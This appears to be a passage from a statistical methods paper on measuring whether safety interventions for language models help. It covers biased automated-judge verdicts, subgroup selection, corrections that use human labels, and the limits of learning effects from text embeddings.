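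Errors that differ between the two conditions are much worse. Let e₁ and e₀ be the measured safe rate minus the true safe rate, with and without the intervention. The measured effect is then

b(W) + e₁(W) − e₀(W).

In the running example, half of the answers to cipher prompts are safe in both conditions. Suppose the intervention makes the model add a warning to its answers, and the judge wrongly labels as safe 10% of unsafe answers without a warning but 30% of those with one. The measured safe rate on cipher prompts is then 55% at baseline and 65% with the intervention, so the intervention seems to help by 10 points when it has no effect on safety there. If the judge scores answers to all other kinds of prompt correctly, the measured targeting gain rises from 5 to 7.5 points.

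Fresh prompts do not reveal this error, because the judge makes the same error on them. With 500 cipher prompts, each run with and without the intervention, the false effect is about 3.2 standard errors above zero, and more prompts make it look more certain. None of the guarantees for the lower limit applies, because they all concern the mean of the recorded outcome.

Choosing a subgroup makes the bias from judge errors worse. Suppose an intervention does nothing, but the judge's errors favour it by 4 points in half of the categories and count against it by 4 points in the other half. The errors cancel in the average effect. But a developer who uses the intervention only in categories with a positive measured effect will report an average gain of 2 points across all categories, even with unlimited data.

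Afrasyab's experiment is evidence of unequal errors. On 66 answers that clinicians could assess, the main judge flagged all six that they considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. That false alarm rate cannot have applied to the wrapper's answers in the main test, because the judge flagged only 24.7% of them. The clinicians' sample included answers to a prompt that forced the model to commit to a diagnosis, so the judge may flag confident answers more often, and the wrapper discourages such answers.

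The choice of judge also affected some models far more than others. The main judge's unsafe rate was 54 points higher than the second judge's for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. In a further test with contradictory evidence, the wrapper seemed to harm Gemini by the main judge's scores and help it by the second's. Two clinicians rated all 46 disputed answers they could assess as safe, in agreement with the second judge.

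Afrasyab checked whether the judge was rewarding the wrapper's section headings. The unsafe rate was 22.9% under the wrapper and 79.8% under a prompt that used the same headings but told the model to commit to an answer, so the headings alone do not earn a safe label. The check does not rule out that the judge is too strict with confident answers, because the two prompts also differ in how confident an answer they call for.

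### What human labels can repair

A developer can correct the scores by having people label a random sample of the pairs. If each pair has a known probability π of receiving human labels, the corrected score is

judge's score + (L/π) × (human score − judge's score),

where L is 1 if people labelled the pair and 0 otherwise. The average of the last term is exactly the judge's average error with its sign reversed, so the corrected score has the right mean for any subgroup learned from earlier prompts, however bad the judge is. The sequential estimator can use it directly, as long as the corrected scores also train the learner or the developer accepts a worse subgroup. A poor judge makes the interval wider but does not invalidate it.

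If people label 200 of the 500 cipher pairs, the margin for the corrected cipher effect is about 7.7 points, compared with 9.8 if the developer used only the human labels. With 50 labelled pairs, the judge's error of 10 points would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the developer could easily overlook it.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's rates of correct and false alarms, then adjusts the threshold for certifying that a model's failure rate is below some limit. The guarantee holds for finite samples and allows for uncertainty in the estimated rates, but it covers only one failure rate. To apply the method to a targeting gain, the developer would have to estimate both rates separately for each kind of prompt under each condition. In the running example that means 16 rates, and pooling them would bring back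 the false cipher subgroup.

Rare failures limit both methods. A random sample may contain almost no unsafe answers, which makes it hard to estimate how many the judge misses. Afrasyab estimated that the judge caught every unsafe answer, but the 95% interval runs from 61% to 100%. A developer can label some prompts, such as those from dangerous categories, more often if the corrected score uses the right π for each prompt. But the developer can't label only the answers the judge flagged, because those never include its misses.

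Human labels contain errors too. Three clinicians labeled 90 answers, but Afrasyab discarded one clinician's labels because that clinician had marked 88% of the answers as unsafe and given nearly identical reasons for most of them. The clinicians did not know which prompt had produced each answer, but the wrapper's headings may have revealed it. If people also react to an answer's style, the correction replaces the judge's bias with theirs.

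Ignoring judge error makes intervals too narrow and centers them on the wrong value. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. With errors that size, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value only 57% to 76% of the time, even if the estimate were unbiased.

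### Text as a covariate

Even with perfect verdicts, it would be hard to learn which prompts benefit. Suppose the margin exponent is 1. If the effect depends on d covariates and has no simpler structure, it must have more than d/2 derivatives for learners to reach the rate required by Luedtke and van der Laan's theorem on regret. An effect that is only twice differentiable therefore allows at most three covariates, and an embedding with 768 coordinates would require more than 384 derivatives. There is no reason to expect a safety intervention's effect to be that smooth.

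In theory, the effect is easier to estimate if it is a weighted sum of only 20 of the 768 coordinates. Methods that search for such sums have a typical error of order √(20 × log 768/n) times the noise in one observation. This error shrinks fast enough as n grows, but with 2,000 prompts and the noise level in the 16% trap, it is still about 15 points, larger than most effects a developer would want to find.

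The developer needs only the sign of the effect, which may be easier to learn than its size. Luedtke and van der Laan suggest methods that learn the treatment rule directly, and expect them to do better in some cases. Whitehouse and colleagues' theorem covers rules that split the embedding space with a single flat boundary. Apart from special arrangements, such a boundary can divide up to 769 prompts in any way, so it could fit the noise in a first chunk of 200 prompts perfectly.

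The margin condition looks doubtful for text. A new system prompt may slightly change the answers to every request, so many effects could be tiny and few exactly zero. Suppose 75% of prompts have an effect between 0 and 0.1 points. With a margin exponent of 1, the constant C must be at least 750, which makes the theorem's bound on regret useless at any realistic sample size.

The actual loss may still be small. Even if the learner got the sign wrong on all of those prompts, it would lose at most 0.075 points, about a tenth of the standard error in the paired test of 2,000 prompts. In a test of a million prompts, the same loss would be about two standard errors. The danger in a small test is moderate effects of a few points, which matter but are too small to classify reliably.

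A few well-chosen features may work better than a full embedding. Larsen could partly predict which prompts would get unstable verdicts from eight surface features, such as length and the number of sensitive words, with an AUC of 0.73 (0.5 is guessing). Verdicts were unstable for 89% of copyright requests and for none of the 15 self-harm requests. The analysis was exploratory and did not test an intervention. But an intervention can make a prompt safer only if the baseline sometimes fails on it, so a developer could train a predictor of baseline failure on older data and use its output as one covariate, alongside the topic and the type of attack.

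Sorting prompts into a fixed number of kinds, without looking at the outcomes, avoids the problem for any fixed population. The targeting gain then leaves out differences within each kind. A developer who uses the full embedding can check the learner by training it on a quarter, a half and all of the learning data, then scoring the subgroup it picks each time on the same fresh prompts. If the gain is still rising with more data, the upper limit is probably too low. If the gain levels off, that is weaker evidence that the limit is high enough, because a learner can also stop improving at the wrong subgroup.
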